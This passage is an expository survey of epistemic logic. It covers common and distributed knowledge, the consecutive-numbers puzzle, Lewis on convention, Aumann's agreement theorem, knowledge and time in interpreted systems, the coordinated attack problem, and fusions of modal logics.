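The clause for C_G replaces the infinite list of levels with a single condition on reachable worlds. E_G^k φ is φ preceded by k copies of E_G, so E_G² φ is E_G E_G φ. It is true at w exactly if φ is true at every world reachable from w in k steps, where each step may follow any member's link. Common knowledge requires this for every k, so φ must be true at every world reachable from w.

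In the card game, with G containing Ann and Bob, the operators differ only in which worlds we have to check at 12:

| Operator | Links to follow | Worlds to check at 12 |
|---|---|---|
| K_a | Ann's | 12, 13 |
| K_b | Bob's | 12, 32 |
| E_G | Ann's or Bob's (union) | 12, 13, 32 |
| D_G | links that Ann and Bob share (intersection) | 12 |
| C_G | any chain of Ann's and Bob's links | all six |

Together Ann and Bob have enough information to work out the whole deal, though neither knows the deal alone. Their common knowledge includes only what holds in all six deals, for example that if Ann holds card 2, Bob holds 1 or 3.

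If a belongs to G, then C_G φ implies E_G φ, which implies K_a φ, which implies D_G φ. Adding members to a group can only increase its distributed knowledge and reduce its common knowledge. When every K_a obeys S5, so do D_G and C_G. But E_G does not obey positive introspection, because everyone can know φ without everyone knowing that everyone knows it.

Distributed knowledge becomes an individual's knowledge when people share their data. In an example from *Group Knowledge of Hypothetical Values* (2025), Daniela shows Alex a sheet with her number on it. This replaces Alex's relation in the model with the intersection of his relation and hers. But sharing can also make false something that was distributed knowledge. In the coin example, Ann knows that the coin shows heads and that Bob does not know it. That conjunction is therefore distributed knowledge between them, but it becomes false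 once she tells him how the coin landed.

### The axioms of common knowledge

Two principles govern C_G. The *fixed-point axiom* is

C_G φ ↔ E_G(φ ∧ C_G φ).

A proposition φ is common knowledge if and only if everyone knows both that φ is true and that φ is common knowledge. This axiom is valid because the worlds reachable from a world w are those one step away and those reachable from them.

The axiom does not determine common knowledge by itself. An operator that turned every formula into a contradiction would also satisfy it, because nobody can know a contradiction. Common knowledge is the weakest condition that fits the axiom, or in mathematical terms its greatest fixed point. The *induction rule* guarantees this:

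If φ → E_G(ψ ∧ φ) is valid, then φ → C_G ψ is valid.

To see why, suppose φ is true at w. Then ψ and φ are both true at every world one step away. Since φ is true at those worlds, both are also true at every world two steps away, and so on, so ψ is true at every world reachable from w. Fagin and colleagues show that these two principles, added to the axioms for individual knowledge, are enough to derive every valid formula about common knowledge.

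The induction rule applies when someone says something openly. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), each student in a class knows that the teacher will be late, but may think that nobody else does. Then one of them says so aloud. Let ψ be "the teacher will be late" and φ be "a student has said ψ in front of everyone". Whenever φ is true, everyone knows φ, because they all heard it, and everyone knows ψ. By the rule, ψ is then common knowledge.

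No formula that uses only the operators K_a, K_b and so on can replace C_G. If such a formula has at most n nested operators, its truth at a world depends only on worlds up to n steps away. Suppose n + 2 worlds form a chain, linked alternately by Ann and Bob, and p is true in all of them. Then p is common knowledge at the first world. If p is instead false at the last world, n + 1 steps away, C_G p becomes false at the first world, but every formula with at most n nested K operators and no C_G keeps its truth value there.

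In any finite model, some level E_G^k p coincides with common knowledge of p, but the required k varies from model to model. A fixed k can suffice in a restricted setting. *Common Knowledge in a Logic of Gossips* (2017) studies agents who exchange secrets in calls, and shows that for two such agents and formulas without negation, four levels of "everyone knows" amount to common knowledge.

### The consecutive-numbers puzzle

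In one puzzle, a card has two consecutive natural numbers written on it, one on each side. A referee holds it between Ann and Bob so that each sees one side. In *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle*, van Ditmarsch (2026) finds the first known version in a 1953 book by the mathematician J. E. Littlewood. The puzzle is also called the "Conway paradox", a name van Ditmarsch traces to a mistaken attribution.

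Write (4, 5) for the world in which Ann sees 4 and Bob sees 5. Ann cannot tell it from (4, 3), and Bob cannot tell it from (6, 5). Continuing in both directions gives a chain that starts at (0, 1) and never ends:

```
(0,1) --b-- (2,1) --a-- (2,3) --b-- (4,3) --a-- (4,5) --b-- (6,5) --a-- ...
```

Ann's number is even in every world of this chain. The worlds in which it is odd form a separate chain, (1, 0), (1, 2), (3, 2) and so on, with no link to the first. It is therefore common knowledge at (4, 5) that Ann's number is even.

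Let p be the proposition that neither number is 0. In this chain, p is false only at (0, 1), which is four steps from (4, 5).

| Formula | Lowest world it depends on at (4, 5) | Truth value |
|---|---|---|
| E_G p | (4, 3) | true |
| E_G² p | (2, 3) | true |
| E_G³ p | (2, 1) | true |
| E_G⁴ p | (0, 1) | false |

Ann sees 4, so for all she knows Bob sees 3. If he saw 3, he could not rule out that she saw 2. If she saw 2, she could not rule out that he saw 1, and if he saw 1, he could not rule out that she saw 0. So K_a K_b K_a K_b p is false. With the agents in the opposite order, K_b K_a K_b K_a p is true, because Bob's link from (4, 5) leads up the chain, so a sequence that begins with him needs one more step to get down to (0, 1).

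If the smaller number is m, and m is at least 1, exactly m − 1 nested levels of "everyone knows" hold for the fact that neither number is 0. At (100, 101), 99 levels hold, but this fact is still not common knowledge.

The chain has no upper end, so no upper limit on the numbers is common knowledge either. Bonnay and Égré, in *Common knowledge and bounded rationality*, point out that at (2, 3) both players know that the numbers are below 5, yet it is not common knowledge that they are below 100,000, because "everyone knows that everyone knows" and so on first fails at level 99,997. They consider this too demanding for agents with limited reasoning powers, and give each agent a number of tokens. An agent uses one token for each step she takes through the model, and once she has none left, deeper levels of knowledge add no further requirement. With one token each, the players at (2, 3) have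 common knowledge that both numbers are at most 5. Bonnay and Égré leave open whether this is real common knowledge or an illusion due to the agents' limits.

In the usual form of the puzzle, the players have a conversation:

1. Ann says, "I don't know your number." If she saw 0, she would know that Bob sees 1. This eliminates (0, 1).
2. Bob says, "I don't know your number." He would know it at (1, 0), and also at (2, 1) now that (0, 1) is gone. This eliminates both worlds.
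3. Ann says, "I know your number." Only at (2, 3) and (1, 2) does she have a single possibility left.
4. Bob says, "I know your number," which is true at both.

So one of the numbers must be 2. *Knowing-Value Logic with Successor Arithmetic* (Wang, 2026) formalises this solution in a logic that has terms for numbers and can express "Ann knows the value of Bob's number" directly. The reasoning relies on the arithmetical axiom that 0 is not the successor of any number.

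People were puzzled that such answers could be informative. At (4, 5) both players can predict that the first two answers will be "I don't know". Van Emde Boas, Groenendijk and Stokhof, in *The Conway Paradox*, discuss a version in which each player sees only the number on the other's forehead. They give an argument that the first round conveys nothing, so the game never ends, and a proof by induction that it always ends. The first argument considers only the lowest levels of knowledge. In the card version, everyone at (4, 5) knows in advance that Ann does not see 0, but this becomes common knowledge only when she answers. Her answer removes (0, 1) from the chain, and each further "I don't know" removes the next world. After four such answers, Ann knows Bob's number. The muddy children puzzle depends on the same effect.

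All this requires the model itself to be common knowledge. In *A priori Belief Updates as a Method for Agent Self-Recovery* (2023), one player learned at school that the natural numbers start at 1 and the other that they start at 0, and each assumes the other learned the same. If Ann starts at 1 and sees 1, while Bob starts at 0 and sees 2, Ann says at once that she knows Bob's number. Bob thinks she sees 1 or 3, and in his model she would be unsure in either case, so her true answer contradicts every world he considers possible.

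### Lewis on convention

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Morris Friedell with the first mathematical analysis of common knowledge, in a 1967 report, and David Lewis with the first full philosophical one, in *Convention* (1969). Lewis wanted to explain how people solve coordination problems. In an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, a couple lose each other in a department store. Each should go to the second floor only if they expect the other to go there.

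Suppose they both go, but each thinks the other is acting mindlessly. They meet only by relying on false beliefs about each other, so Lewis does not count this as following a convention. The same problem can arise one level up, if each realises that the other is choosing deliberately but thinks the other takes *them* to be mindless. Since such a mistake is possible at every level, Lewis required common knowledge that both prefer to follow the convention.

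Nobody can think through infinitely many levels, so Lewis looked for a finite *basis* that generates them. Let A be a public state of affairs, such as the couple's having agreed aloud to meet on the second floor, and let ψ be that they will meet there. A is a basis for common knowledge of ψ if three conditions hold:

- everyone knows A;
- whoever knows A knows that everyone knows A;
- whoever knows A knows ψ.

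The last two conditions give E_G A → E_G(ψ ∧ E_G A). This is the premise of the induction rule with E_G A in place of φ, so E_G A → C_G ψ follows. Since everyone in G knows A, ψ is common knowledge.

This version simplifies what Lewis wrote. He wrote about having *reason to believe* rather than knowing, so people can have all the infinitely many reasons without thinking of them. He later called the term "common knowledge" "unfortunate", because what he had defined need not be knowledge, or even true. Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden argued in 2003 that a possible-worlds version also loses Lewis's idea that one fact *indicates* another to someone, which takes more than the first implying the second.

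In S5 models, the endless hierarchy and the greatest fixed point are equivalent. Barwise, in *Three views of common knowledge*, denies that this holds in general, and distinguishes both from the shared situation that gives rise to them. He thinks the fixed point is the best analysis of the everyday notion and that the shared situation helps to explain how people use common knowledge. Lewis's basis is close to such a situation. Common knowledge is much harder to obtain when people lack a shared situation and must rely on messages that may get lost, as in the coordinated attack problem.

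### Aumann's agreement theorem

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) defined common knowledge using partitions, the divisions of worlds into cells that S5 relations produce. The *meet* of Ann's and Bob's partitions is the finest partition that splits no cell of either. Each cell of the meet contains the worlds that can be reached from one another by a series of steps, each within one of Ann's or Bob's cells. An event is therefore common knowledge exactly when it holds throughout the cell of the meet that contains the actual world.

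Aumann used this definition to prove a theorem about probabilities. Its assumptions are as follows:

- Before receiving any information, Ann and Bob assign the same probabilities to all events. This is the *common prior*.
- Their information takes the form of partitions, and each of them calculates a new probability, the *posterior*, by conditioning the prior on the cell that he or she is in.
- It is common knowledge that Ann's posterior for some event H is x and that Bob's is y.

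Then x = y. People with the same prior cannot "agree to disagree", even if they have quite different evidence.

To prove this, let P be the actual cell of the meet and let pr be the prior. P is a union of cells of Ann's partition. Since her posterior is common knowledge, it is x in each of these cells, so pr(H ∩ C) = x · pr(C) for each such cell C. Adding up the cells gives pr(H ∩ P) = x · pr(P). The same calculation with Bob's cells gives pr(H ∩ P) = y · pr(P). Since pr(P) is not zero, x = y.

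An example of Aumann's with four equally likely worlds shows that the theorem fails if Ann and Bob merely know each other's posteriors. The event H holds at worlds 1 and 4, and the actual world is 1.

| World | H | Ann's cell | Ann's posterior | Bob's cell | Bob's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | yes | {1, 2} | 1/2 | {1, 2, 3} | 1/3 |
| 2 | no | {1, 2} | 1/2 | {1, 2, 3} | 1/3 |
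| 3 | no | {3, 4} | 1/2 | {1, 2, 3} | 1/3 |
| 4 | yes | {3, 4} | 1/2 | {4} | 1 |

Ann knows that Bob's posterior is 1/3, and Bob knows that hers is 1/2. But Bob cannot rule out world 3, where Ann would not know whether his posterior is 1/3 or 1. So everyone knows both posteriors, but Bob does not know that everyone knows them.

If they now announce their posteriors in turn, the disagreement disappears. Bob's announcement of 1/3 rules out world 4. Ann's posterior at world 3 would then be 0, so when she announces 1/2 again, she rules out world 3. Bob is left with worlds 1 and 2, and his posterior rises to 1/2. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 how such exchanges lead to agreement.

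Aumann's theorem requires the partitions to be common knowledge, but he argues that this adds no further assumption, because a full description of a world includes how each person gets information there. The theorem also assumes a common prior, which is harder to justify. Aumann took this assumption from the game theorist John Harsanyi, who held that rational people can differ in their probabilities only because they have different information. The main objection is that this doctrine lacks independent support. Its defenders usually argue that people with the same information have no basis for different probabilities, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, one can reply that this merely restates the doctrine. Aumann conceded that his theorem might count as evidence against the doctrine, since people who respect each other's opinions do openly disagree about probabilities.

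He replied that such people may suspect each other of systematic errors in handling evidence, of the kind the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had documented. In that case they lack common knowledge that both have updated correctly, and they can disagree even with a common prior. This explains many ordinary disagreements, but it is less convincing when two people trust each other's reasoning completely and still differ. The reply also defends the common prior only against a counterexample and gives no reason to accept it.

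## Knowledge over time: runs, local states and memory

The Kripke models so far describe a single moment. When Ann and Bob kept answering "I don't know" in the consecutive-numbers puzzle, we had to delete worlds by hand, because nothing in the logic represented the passing of time. Sato proposed a first formal logic of knowledge and time in 1977, and computer scientists took up the idea in the 1980s to analyse distributed systems, in which several processors work together by exchanging messages. The agents in such a system can even include wires and message buffers, to which Fagin and colleagues find it useful to ascribe knowledge.

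### Local states, runs and points

The standard model is the *interpreted system*. One builds it in five steps:

1. Each agent has a *local state* at each moment, which contains all the information she has then. For a program, this might be the contents of its memory.
2. The environment also has a state. It records whatever else matters, such as a message that is still on its way.
3. A *global state* lists the environment's state and the local state of every agent.
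4. A *run* assigns a global state to each of the times 0, 1, 2 and so on. It is one complete history of the system, and the system as a whole is a set of runs.
5. A *point* (r, n) is a run r together with a time n. A valuation fixes which atoms are true at each point.

Agent a cannot tell the point (r, n) from the point (s, m) if her local state is the same at both, which we write (r, n) ~_a (s, m). She knows φ at (r, n) exactly if φ is true at every point (s, m) with (r, n) ~_a (s, m).

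An interpreted system is therefore a Kripke model whose worlds are points. Having the same local state is a reflexive, symmetric and transitive relation, so knowledge obeys S5. The modeller's choice of what goes into an agent's local state determines which possibilities she may exclude. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, compare several choices. If a processor's local state is the complete history of what it has observed, it knows as much as it could. If its local state is only the present contents of its memory, it may forget. Even an agent whose local state never changes knows whatever is true at all points of all runs.

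Two operators describe what happens along a run. The formula ○φ ("next φ") means that φ is true one moment later, and φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") means that ψ is true now or later and φ is true until then:

- ○φ is true at (r, n) exactly if φ is true at (r, n + 1);
- φ U ψ is true at (r, n) exactly if ψ is true at some (r, m) with m ≥ n, and φ is true at every (r, k) with n ≤ k < m.

The formula ◇φ ("φ now or at some later time") abbreviates *true* U φ, where *true* is any tautology, and □φ ("φ from now on") abbreviates ¬◇¬φ.

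### The coin over time

Suppose the coin is already under the cup at time 0, and Ann looks at it at time 1. There are two runs, h and t. The coin shows heads throughout h and tails throughout t. Both agents have a clock. From time 1 on, Ann's local state also contains what she saw, while Bob's contains only the time.

```
time         0              1              2
run h:     heads -------> heads -------> heads -------> ...
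             |              |              |
            a, b            b              b
             |              |              |
run t:     tails -------> tails -------> tails -------> ...
```

The arrows show time passing, and the vertical lines link points that an agent cannot tell apart. The column for time 1 is the two-world model we began with.

The formula ○K_a heads is true at (h, 0), because at the next moment Ann knows that the coin shows heads. But K_a ○heads is false there, because at time 0 she cannot rule out run t, where the coin will show tails. So the principle ○K_a φ → K_a ○φ fails for Ann because she learns something.

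The converse, K_a ○φ → ○K_a φ, holds for Ann for every φ. If K_a ○φ is true at time 0, then φ is true at both points of time 1, so Ann knows φ at time 1. From then on she considers only one run possible, and both sides of the implication mean that φ is true at the next point.

If Ann forgot at time 2 what she had seen, this converse would fail too. At (h, 1) she would know that the coin will show heads at the next moment, but at (h, 2) she would not know that it shows heads.

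Both principles hold for Bob, who can never tell the two runs apart. His knowledge still grows, because at time 1 he knows that Ann knows whether the coin shows heads, and at time 0 she did not yet know. He could predict in advance that she would, since she looks at the coin in both runs.

### Clocks, memory and learning

Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi, in *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, study four properties that a system may have.

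**Synchrony.** If (r, n) ~_a (s, m), then n = m. Every agent always knows what time it is.

Agent a has **perfect recall** if, whenever a cannot tell two points apart, a has gone through the same sequence of local states up to each point, ignoring immediate repetitions. For example, l, l, l′, l, l is treated as l, l′, l.

**No learning** means that if agent a cannot tell two points apart, she goes through the same sequence of local states from both points on, again ignoring repetitions.

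**Unique initial state.** All runs start in the same global state.

Leaving out repeated local states matters for agents without a clock, who do not notice time passing while their local state stays the same. Van der Meyden's *Properties of Knowledge and Time* gives an example in which an agent goes through the states aaabbaacc… in one run and abaaaaaaaaaaaaaacc… in another. Without the repetitions, both sequences become a, b, a, c and so on.

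Perfect recall has an equivalent form that is easier to use in proofs. If agent a cannot tell (r, n) from (s, m), then each earlier point of r was indistinguishable to her from some point of s no later than (s, m). So if she considers run s possible now, she considered it possible at every earlier point.

Witzel (2010), in *Characterizing perfect recall using next-step temporal operators in S5 and sub-S5*, points out that an agent with perfect recall must still lose some knowledge when she learns something. Before Ann looks at the coin, she knows that she does not know which side is up. After she looks, this is no longer true, so she no longer knows it. She keeps the information she had about which run she is in.

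Richard Ladner and John Reif introduced the no learning property in 1986 with blindfold games in mind. It fits a player who carries out a fixed plan and observes nothing on the way, though it otherwise seems an odd thing to require of an agent. In the coin example, Bob has this property and Ann does not.

### Why synchrony needs no axiom

The basic axiom system for knowledge and time consists of S5 for each agent and the following axioms for time:

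- ○φ ∧ ○(φ → ψ) → ○ψ
- ○¬φ ↔ ¬○φ
- φ U ψ ↔ ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ○(φ U ψ))

The second axiom holds because every point has exactly one successor. The system also has two rules. The first is that if φ is provable, so is ○φ. The second is that if χ → (¬ψ ∧ ○χ) is provable, so is χ → ¬(φ U ψ), because once χ is true, it stays true and ψ stays false.

None of these axioms involves both knowledge and time. Halpern and colleagues prove that the axiom system is complete for the class of all interpreted systems, as one would expect, since an agent's present local state need not depend on her past ones. More surprisingly, it is also complete for synchronous systems, in which agents always know the time, so synchrony adds no new laws. The same holds for systems with a unique initial state and for systems with both properties.

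We can turn any system into a synchronous one without changing which formulas are satisfiable. Suppose Ann has no clock and cannot tell (r, 3) from (s, 7). In a synchronous system she could not confuse these points, because their times differ. So we make a new run that begins with three filler moments, in which every agent has a special dummy state, and then continues like s from time 7 on. This run reaches the situation of (s, 7) at time 3. We do the same for every run, every starting point in it and every number of filler moments, and then add the time to every local state.

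Every situation of the old system now occurs at every time n. So at time 3, Ann knows the time but still considers the same situations possible as in the old system. The operators ○ and U concern only the present and future, so the filler before time 3 doesn't affect which formulas are true then. Halpern and colleagues use this kind of filler in their completeness proof. Adding one moment to the start of every run is enough to give the system a unique initial state.

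The argument fails once the language can refer to the past. French, van der Meyden and Reynolds (2005), in *Axioms for Logics of Knowledge and Past Time*, add the operators "yesterday" and "since". A formula can then express that x is true now and has so far been true at exactly the even times. Ann considers only points at the present time possible, so if she cannot rule this out, the time must be even. She therefore knows that if any other atom y has followed the same pattern, it is true now as well.

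To derive such laws, French and colleagues use a rule with no temporal operator. If α → β is provable and α and β have no atoms in common, then α → K_a β is provable. Without shared atoms, α can imply β only through what it implies about the time, and in a synchronous system every agent knows the time. A second rule allows a proof to use extra atoms as a clock.

### Five axioms linking knowledge and time

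Perfect recall and no learning do lead to new laws, even in a language that looks only forward. Halpern and colleagues discuss five axioms:

| Axiom | Formula | Added to the basic system, complete for |
|---|---|---|
| KT1 | K_a □φ → □K_a φ | (valid with perfect recall, but too weak) |
| KT2 | K_a ○φ → ○K_a φ | perfect recall and synchrony |
| KT3 | K_a φ₁ ∧ ○(K_a φ₂ ∧ ¬K_a φ₃) → ¬K_a ¬(K_a φ₁ U (K_a φ₂ U ¬φ₃)) | perfect recall |
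| KT4 | (K_a φ₁ U K_a φ₂) → K_a(K_a φ₁ U K_a φ₂) | no learning |
| KT5 | ○K_a φ → K_a ○φ | no learning and synchrony |

KT2 and KT5 are the two principles from the coin example. To prove KT2, suppose that K_a ○φ is true at (r, n), and take any point that Ann cannot tell from (r, n + 1). By synchrony this point has the form (s, n + 1), and by perfect recall she could not tell (s, n) from (r, n). So ○φ is true at (s, n), and φ is true at (s, n + 1). For KT5, suppose that Ann cannot tell (r, n) from (s, n). If she does not learn, she will not be able to tell (r, n + 1) from (s, n + 1), so whatever she knows at (r, n + 1) is true at (s, n + 1).

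KT2 can fail for an agent who remembers everything but has no clock. From time 1 on, Ann sits in a windowless room and her local state does not change. At time 0, before she enters, she knows that a lamp outside will be lit at time 1 and at no other time, so she knows that it will be lit at the next moment. At time 1 she cannot tell time 1 from time 2, so she does not know that the lamp is lit, although it is.

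KT4 means that if Ann's knowledge is going to develop in a certain way, she already knows that it will. In the coin example this fails at (h, 0), where Ann will eventually know that the coin shows heads but does not know that she will.

### A memory failure that KT1 does not detect

KT1 means that if Ann knows φ will always be true, then she will always know φ. It follows from perfect recall even without synchrony. If Ann will later consider a point of run s possible, she must now consider an earlier point of s possible. Because Ann now knows □φ, it is true at that earlier point, so φ is true at the later one.

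In an early draft of their textbook, Fagin and colleagues conjectured that KT1 is the only additional axiom needed for perfect recall. In *Axioms for knowledge and time in distributed systems with perfect recall*, van der Meyden (1994) showed that the conjecture was false and proved completeness for such systems.

The lamp flashes red and green in turn for a while and then goes off for good. For every number of flashes, there is a run in which the last flash is red and a run in which it is green. Ann sees the lamp but has no memory, so her only local states are *red*, *green* and *off*. When the lamp goes off, she forgets which colour came last.

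KT1 nevertheless holds in this system. Suppose the lamp is red and Ann knows that φ will always be true. She cannot rule out any point at which the lamp is red, so φ is true at every point that comes after a red flash. For any point, there is a longer run containing a point that has exactly the same future but comes after a red flash, so φ is true there. Formulas do not refer to the past, so φ is also true at the original point. Thus φ is true everywhere, and Ann will always know it. The same argument works if the lamp is green. If it is off, her local state never changes again.

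KT3 does detect the failure. It means that if Ann knows φ₁ now, and at the next moment will know φ₂ but not φ₃, then she cannot now rule out a run in which she knows φ₁ for a while, then knows φ₂ for a while, and then φ₃ is false. Suppose the lamp is showing its last flash, which is red. Let φ₁ be "the lamp is red", φ₂ "the lamp is off", and φ₃ "the lamp has not gone off after green". At the next moment Ann will know φ₂ but not φ₃, because she will have forgotten the red flash. KT3 therefore requires a run in which the lamp goes straight from red to off and yet has gone off after green. There is no such run, so KT3 is false at this point.

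With perfect recall KT3 is always true. If Ann will not know φ₃ at the next moment, there is a point (s, m) that she will then consider possible, where φ₃ is false. Her list of past local states is the same in s as in the actual run. So s passes through a stage with her present local state and then stays in her next one until (s, m), which is the course of events that KT3 requires. (If her local state does not change at the next moment, she already considers (s, m) possible now.)

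KT1 follows from KT3. If we take a tautology for both φ₁ and φ₂, KT3 reduces to K_a □φ₃ → ○K_a φ₃. Substituting □φ for φ₃ then gives K_a □φ → ○K_a □φ, so if Ann knows □φ now, she will still know it at the next moment and, by repeating the step, at every later moment.

KT3 is hard to read because it describes memory in a language without past-time operators. With "since" (S), Halpern and colleagues can replace it with (K_a φ S K_a ψ) → K_a(K_a φ S K_a ψ), the mirror image of KT4. Witzel found an axiom for perfect recall that needs neither "since" nor "until". Suppose Ann knows φ, knows that φ will be true after any next event, and will still know the latter after event e. Then she will know φ after e. These three assumptions cover the only three reasons a perfect-recall agent in his models can consider a history possible after e: she already considered it possible before e, it extends such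 a history by one event, or it extends by one event another history that she considers possible after e.

Halpern and colleagues also had to choose between two definitions of no learning. Let the lamp be off at first and then flash red and green for ever, starting with red in one run and green in the other. Every local state that lies ahead of Ann in one run also lies ahead of her in the other, and Halpern and Vardi had earlier counted this as no learning. But KT4 fails, since "off until red" is true only in the run where red comes first. The later definition therefore also requires the states to come in the same order.

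### Combining the properties

KT3 and KT4 together are complete for systems with perfect recall and no learning, and KT2 and KT5 together are complete for synchronous systems with the same two properties. In these synchronous systems, "Ann knows that next" and "next, Ann knows that" are interchangeable, so the systems are closely related to the product frames discussed in the next section.

If a synchronous system has no learning and a unique initial state, we must also add the axiom K_a φ ↔ K_b φ for all agents a and b. No agent can rule out any run at time 0, and without learning no agent can do so later, so all agents always know the same things.

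If we require no learning and a unique initial state but not synchrony, the valid formulas for two or more agents are too complex for any complete axiom system. The same is true in most cases when we add common knowledge. With at least two agents, a complete system then exists only if we require neither perfect recall nor no learning, or if we require no learning together with both synchrony and a unique initial state.

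*Interactions between Knowledge and Time in a First-Order Logic for Multi-Agent Systems* (Belardinelli and Lomuscio 2014) extends the positive results to a language with quantifiers that allows at most one free variable inside any knowledge or time operator. The language can still express that, for every resource, it is common knowledge that the resource stays available to everyone until someone requests it. But it excludes "whenever x has requested y, Ann knows that x has requested y", because both x and y are free inside the knowledge operator.

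### The coordinated attack problem

Jim Gray introduced the coordinated attack problem in 1978. Two generals, Ann and Bob, have camped their divisions on two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. If both attack at the same time, they win. If only one attacks, that division loses. They have no plan yet, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who needs an hour for the trip and may be captured on the way. Tonight he happens to get through every time. How long do they need to agree on an attack?

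Ann sends the message "Let's attack at dawn". It arrives, but she does not know that, so she will not attack yet. Bob sends a confirmation. It arrives too, but Bob does not know that, and he knows that Ann will not attack without it. So Ann has to confirm the confirmation, and so on. We can arrange the possible runs by the number of messages that arrive:

```
no plan --b-- 0 --a-- 1 --b-- 2 --a-- 3 --b-- 4 --a-- ...
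```

In the run on the far left, Ann does not want to attack and sends nothing. Bob cannot tell this run from run 0, in which her first message gets lost. Ann cannot tell run 0 from run 1, in which her message arrives but Bob's reply gets lost. The runs form the same kind of chain as in the consecutive-numbers puzzle. After k messages have arrived, the far-left run is k + 1 steps away, so exactly k levels of "everyone knows" hold for the fact that Ann wants to attack. Common knowledge would therefore take infinitely many messages.

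Halpern and Moses prove that the generals cannot manage with fewer levels of knowledge, and that a cleverer exchange of messages would not help. They assume that each general follows a fixed protocol, which determines what to do from what the general has observed, and that neither attacks if no message ever arrives.

We first show that an attack requires common knowledge. Let ψ be "both generals are attacking". If ψ is true, Ann attacks at every point she cannot tell from the present one, because she has observed the same things there. Since the protocol is correct, Bob attacks at those points too. So Ann knows ψ, and by the same argument so does Bob. This gives ψ → E_G ψ, and the induction rule then gives ψ → C_G ψ.

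The second step is to show that unreliable messages cannot create common knowledge. Suppose φ is common knowledge in a run in which k messages have arrived, and Bob received the last one. Ann cannot tell this run from one in which that message got lost and nothing has reached Bob since. If something is common knowledge, it is also common knowledge at every point that a member of the group considers possible. So φ is common knowledge in the second run, where fewer messages have arrived. We can repeat this until no messages are left, so φ is common knowledge after k messages only if it would have been common knowledge at that time if no messages had arrived. Since the generals do not attack when no message arrives, ψ never becomes common knowledge, so neither general ever attacks in any correct protocol.

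New facts can still become common knowledge in other ways. For example, if everyone can see the same clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock. Messages that may get lost add nothing to this common knowledge.

The same argument works if every message is certain to arrive but may take arbitrarily long. A fixed limit on the delay does not solve the problem either. Suppose Ann's message to Bob arrives either at once or after one second, and does not mention when she sent it. Ann has to wait one second before she knows that Bob has it. Bob may have received it at once, so he has to wait one second after receiving it before he knows that Ann knows this. Since he may instead have received it a second late, Ann has to wait two seconds after sending it before she knows that he knows. Each further level of "Ann knows that Bob knows" takes another second, so it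 never becomes common knowledge that Bob has the message.

The difficulty comes from uncertainty about the delay. If the message always took exactly one second, it would be common knowledge one second after Ann sent it that she had done so. The same would be true if Ann and Bob shared a clock and she wrote the time on the message. When a fact becomes common knowledge in a group, every member's local state has to change at the same instant. Real networks always have some uncertainty about timing, and Halpern and Moses prove that under such uncertainty nothing becomes common knowledge that was not common knowledge at the start.

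### What groups can attain instead

Networks do reach agreements in practice, because most tasks do not require everyone to act at exactly the same instant. Halpern and Moses define weaker notions by putting a weaker operator in place of E_G, "everyone knows", in the fixed-point axiom and again taking the weakest condition that fits it:

| Notion | "Everyone knows" becomes | Messages can create it if |
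|---|---|---|
| ε-common knowledge | everyone knows at some time within an interval of length ε around now | they reach everyone within ε of one another |
| eventual common knowledge | everyone knows at some time in the run | they are certain to arrive, however late |
| timestamped common knowledge | everyone knows when their own clock shows T | delays have a limit and clocks differ by a limited amount |

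Each notion corresponds to a kind of coordination. With ε-common knowledge, agents can act within ε time units of one another, which is enough for many protocols that processors use to agree on a value. Timestamped common knowledge suits protocols that work in phases, with the phase number serving as the clock. If all clocks always agree, timestamped common knowledge is the same as common knowledge at time T.

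These notions do not help the two generals, whose messages may never arrive. Halpern and Moses prove that no protocol can guarantee even that if one general attacks, the other will eventually attack. *Common Knowledge Revisited* also lists probabilistic common knowledge among the weaker variants. The generals can realistically hope for a probabilistic guarantee, since under suitable assumptions about how often messengers get through, a protocol can ensure that if one attacks, the other very probably will too.

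Defining these notions by a fixed point can require more than the endless list of finite levels does, although the two are equivalent for ordinary common knowledge in S5 models. Suppose that the generals exchange confirmations forever and every one arrives. Then each finite level of "everyone will at some time know that everyone will at some time know …" holds from the start for the fact that Ann wants to attack, but this fact is never eventual common knowledge.

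Strictly speaking, even people in the same room cannot make a new fact common knowledge, because they take it in at slightly different moments. When a student says aloud that the teacher will be late, the class can still safely act as if this were common knowledge, as long as nothing they ever observe conflicts with the assumption that they all understood at the same instant. Halpern and Moses call such an assumption *internally knowledge consistent*, even though it may be false.

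## Products of frames: combining time and knowledge in one grid

The two runs of the coin example form a grid. Time passes along the rows, and an agent's uncertainty links the points within a column. Bob's links are the same in every column, while Ann's link between the two runs disappears once she looks at the coin. Modal logicians have a general construction for grids like Bob's, the *product* of two frames. It is easiest to understand by comparison with the *fusion*, a simpler way of combining logics that leaves their operators unconnected.

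### Fusion

Let L₁ and L₂ be modal logics with the operators □₁ and □₂, respectively. Each operator works as K_a does, so □₁φ is true at a world exactly if φ is true at every world to which the relation R₁ leads. (Boxes with subscripts are general operators, unlike the □ for "from now on".) The fusion L₁ ⊗ L₂ is the smallest normal modal logic that contains both L₁ and L₂. We axiomatise it by combining the axioms of both logics and allowing formulas containing both operators to be substituted into them. If L₁ has axiom T, for example, the fusion contains □₁□₂p → □₂p.

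A frame for the fusion of L₁ and L₂ is one set of worlds with two relations, R₁ and R₂. The worlds with R₁ alone must form a frame for L₁, and the worlds with R₂ alone must form a frame for L₂. There is no condition relating R₁ to R₂.

S5 for n agents is the fusion of n copies of S5, since each agent's knowledge obeys S5 and no axiom connects K_a with K_b. The basic system for knowledge and time is also a fusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Combining Logics* (2007) credits Richmond Thomason with introducing fusion in 1984 and finds early examples in Melvin Fitting's 1969 work.

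Kurucz, in *Combining Modal Logics*, collects the properties that a fusion inherits from its two parts:

- If both logics are consistent, the fusion proves nothing new about □₁ alone or □₂ alone.
- If both are complete for classes of frames that are closed under disjoint unions, the fusion is complete for the frames just described.
- If both have the *finite model property*, which means that every formula they do not prove is false in some finite model, so does the fusion.
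- If both are decidable, so is the fusion.

The proofs of the last three build a model by alternating between the two logics. Suppose we want a model of K_a p ∧ ¬K_a K_b p.

1. Replace K_b p with a new atom q. This leaves K_a p ∧ ¬K_a q, which contains only Ann's operator.
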